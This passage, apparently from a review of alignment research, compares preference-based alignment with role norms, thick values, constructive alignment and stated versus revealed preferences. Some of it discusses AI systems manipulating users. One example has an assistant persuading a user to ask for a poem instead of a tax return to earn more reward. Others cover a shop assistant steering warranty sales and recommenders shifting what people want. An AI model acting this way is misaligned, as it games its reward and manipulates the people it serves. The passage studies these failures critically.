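Yudkowsky sets a stricter limit for people. Someone helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Present-day assistants seem closer to this human helper than to a superintelligence, since their models of users are also unreliable. Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reserves the proposal for extremely advanced AI whose developers are extremely confident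 they can align it on complicated targets.

### Norms suited to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target, whether actual or improved. They attribute four theses to what they call the preferentist approach:

1. People's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
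3. An AI system that serves one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
4. An AI system that serves many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

Their argument against the first thesis is that people build preferences out of values such as honesty or health, and that these values sometimes can't be traded off against each other. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy and facing a serious risk of poverty, or moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. If they can't rank the two options, a utility function can't represent that gap in their ranking. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a study in which about half the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference.

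Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the second by citing Thornley's rule for avoiding exploitation with incomplete preferences, and add that maximising many utility functions would take an impractical amount of computation. The third is difficult to apply if a person's preferences change, because the system must then decide which preferences to serve. The fourth adds the difficulty of comparing people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but this doesn't settle whether the developer should allow it, and copyright holders might reasonably have a veto.

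The approach they criticise seems common. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 percent used some form of utility maximisation.

The way they chose the papers partly explains these figures. They started from four influential papers about training AI on human preferences or feedback, and collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited at least one of them. Such papers are likely to use preferences. The reviewers agreed about 85 percent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences, but only 75 percent of the time on whether it defined values. They also report that 53 percent of the papers treated values as static, but the reviewers agreed on this only about half the time,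 so that figure is unreliable.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh cost against quality or comfort. They worry about a general assistant that adds up its rewards across many tasks. If it typically earns 5 points for writing a poem and 2 for preparing a tax return, it can gain 3 points by persuading a user who needs a tax return to ask for a poem instead. Making the reward depend on the instruction doesn't help, because the assistant still gains by getting the user to change the instruction.

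They propose preferences that are complete only locally. For any fixed sequence of instructions, the assistant ranks every way of carrying them out, so it prefers a good poem to a bad one and an accurate tax return to a careless one. It has no preference between outcomes with different sequences of instructions. Scoring all sequences equally wouldn't achieve this, because the chance to write a slightly better poem would then make the assistant prefer being asked for poems. If the sequences are instead left unranked, that chance needn't create a preference, just as an extra $500 needn't settle someone's choice between teaching and playing in an orchestra.

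Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into large systems. Their proposal also does not solve the warranty problem. Once the assistant is told to help someone buy a laptop, it has a complete ranking of things to say, and the breakdown message may rank highest.

For that problem, they rely on the idea of a good assistant, which is unsure what the user wants and doesn't assume that a preference from one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is better. It gives the user's values priority over passing requests, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm other people. On this view, the shop's assistant should say how many laptops break down and how many don't, even if this reduces sales.

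Developers already do something like this when they ask annotators which reply is more helpful or less harmful. The annotators judge the replies against a standard rather than saying which one they would want for themselves, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat their answers as evidence about the standard. This describes much RLHF data better than "human preferences" does, but it doesn't make the data more reliable. Judgments of helpfulness also change with wording, order and the annotator's state, and somebody has to decide which judgments to trust. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms, which would at least make that decision public.

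Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to have more information about why people choose as they do. Someone who ranks a career above relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and the ranking is the same either way. The researchers propose "thick" models of value, which record what a value consists of and what justifies it. An assistant with such a model might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life. The researchers acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical and that few such systems exist.

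### Preferences that change through use

All of these targets become harder to define if using the system changes what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that this is normal. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary urges to lasting values, and as formed partly through interaction with tools and other people. An AI system therefore helps to produce the preferences that developers use to judge it. One of their examples is a casual listener who becomes an obsessive fan over a weekend of YouTube recommendations. By the end, the recommendations match a desire they helped to create.

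In their model, the person's preferences θ and beliefs b are part of what the system affects, along with the state of the world x. Each step follows the probabilities

P(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁ | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ).

Here a is what the system does, and m is how it presents information, frames options or asks for input. In the warranty example, a is offering the warranty and m is the message. Ordinary reward learning leaves θ fixed, so it cannot represent an assistant that makes its users more anxious about breakdowns.

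Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being only within five constraints:

- Inner coherence: it shouldn't create much conflict between layers of preference, such as an urge to keep watching and a commitment to sleep.
- Reflective endorsement: the person should approve of what happened when looking back at the end.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
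- Epistemic integrity: factual errors that affect the person's preferences shouldn't grow.
- Empowerment: the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The constraints have to work together. A system could satisfy reflective endorsement by changing people so that they approve of it, so there must also be a limit on influence, which is hard to define. Suppose someone would want short videos for 30 percent of their viewing time under the baseline, and the limit is 5 percentage points in any week. Under Kanwal and Tran's definition, a recommender that raises this to 34 percent in the first week and keeps it there stays within the limit, while one that adds one point each week exceeds it in the sixth. The definition limits the distance from the baseline, although they describe it as a limit on the speed of change.

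Their measure also compares averages. If a recommender were equally likely to push this person to 10 percent or to 50, the average would still be 30 and the measured influence would be zero. A developer could fix this by comparing the full range of possible outcomes. Choosing the baseline is harder, because leaving preferences alone may be the worst option for someone with an addiction. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this, and leave the baseline and most of the other measures open. They also discuss a stricter rule, which would allow only policies at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. They point out that this rule would often result in doing nothing.

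The evidence that platforms influence people is stronger than the evidence that they change lasting preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw affected the emotions they expressed. In another study, giving up Facebook before the 2018 US election reduced political polarisation and increased well-being. Neither result shows that people came to value different things. Research on choices provides closer evidence, since people often like an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak. Framing and decoys are also most likely to work when preferences are weak, so an assistant that sways a hesitant customer may create a preference that later looks like evidence that the assistant was right.

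### Past choices or written instructions

Developers who want a system to serve a particular person can learn from what the person chooses or ask what the person wants. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two in an online experiment. 267 Americans each chose one gamble from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. They could look back at their choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. They then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agents' choices.

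For each person, one AI agent received the 13 earlier choices and another received the written instructions. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. The agents with past choices matched 74 percent of the new choices, and the agents with instructions matched 71 percent. The difference is statistically reliable but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. With no information about the person, the model matched 65 percent, so past choices added 9 points and instructions added 6.

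Two past choices worked as well as the instructions, as long as they came from the harder problems. Two choices from easy problems raised the match rate only to 68 percent, because almost everyone answers easy questions the same way. The instructions seem to have fallen short because people found it hard to describe their preferences. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's 13 choices, the match rate was 73 percent. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's.

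The comparison also depended on how often people made Allais-type choices, which violate the independence axiom. Each person had four chances to show this pattern or its reverse. The table gives the match rates that Ellis and Huang's regression implies.

| Allais-type patterns | Agent with instructions (%) | Agent with past choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 78 |
| 2 | 69 | 73 |
| 4 | 61 | 68 |

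Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more of these patterns have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. Carelessness could also explain part of the decline. The count includes patterns in both directions, so someone who chose at random would show two of the four on average. No agent could predict that person well. It is less obvious why carelessness would hurt the instructions more than the choices, though a careless person may also write poor instructions.

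A standard expected utility model fitted to the same 13 choices correctly predicted 75 percent of the new choices, about as many as Claude did, and prospect theory gave similar results. With so few choices per person, a context-free utility predicted about as well as a large language model or a psychological theory. The small difference between these methods also suggests that a more capable AI model wouldn't have helped much.

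People were poor judges of which agent would serve them better. Excluding ties, 56 percent picked the agent that matched more of their choices, a result that could be due to chance. When a person's instructions conflicted with their past behaviour and the model was given both, Claude followed the instructions in 67 percent of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49 percent. A developer's choice of model may therefore decide which takes priority.

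The experiment measures how well an agent reproduces people's choices, which is the right test only if the agent should be trained to satisfy those choices. Suppose someone writes "always take the higher average payout" and then breaks the rule when a gamble feels risky. By Ellis and Huang's measure, an agent that follows the written rule has failed. But the person may have written the rule to avoid acting on that feeling.

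### Whether people want an assistant to correct them

People could settle some of these cases by saying whether they want an assistant to follow their choices or correct them. Few experiments test this directly, and the nearest studies ask slightly different questions. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people made choices about risk, delayed rewards and other matters, then predicted what a chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user. Their predictions closely followed their own choices. Many users may therefore hand over a decision expecting the assistant to choose as they would, without silently correcting them.

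*People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI* describes a study by Yasmin Wiesenfeld and Oded Nov of health and financial advice. People preferred to get the options and a recommendation from a human expert, but only the options from an AI system. Correcting someone's biases goes further than making a recommendation, so this suggests that many people would object to an AI system doing it. But the study was about advice, and someone who doesn't want a chatbot's opinion on investments might still want a warning that they are reacting to the wording of an offer.

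Correcting bias can also make a system less popular, even when it improves the advice. *Do Humans Prefer Debiased AI Algorithms?* tested a program that recommends college majors. Removing gender bias made its recommendations fairer and more accurate, but the researchers report an apparent conflict between fairness and users' preferences. Gender bias in a recommender differs from a framing effect in the user's own choices, but the result still matters for training because a developer who rewarded the program for pleasing users could restore the bias.

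In an article on the news site Good Good Good, researchers describe experiments in which people saw more bias in an algorithm's decisions than in their own, even when the algorithm had learned from their choices. People were also more likely to correct their biases after seeing them in the algorithm. An assistant may therefore be able to help people correct themselves. For example, it could show a customer that they tend to buy warranties after reading about breakdowns but not after reading about reliability, then ask what they want to do.
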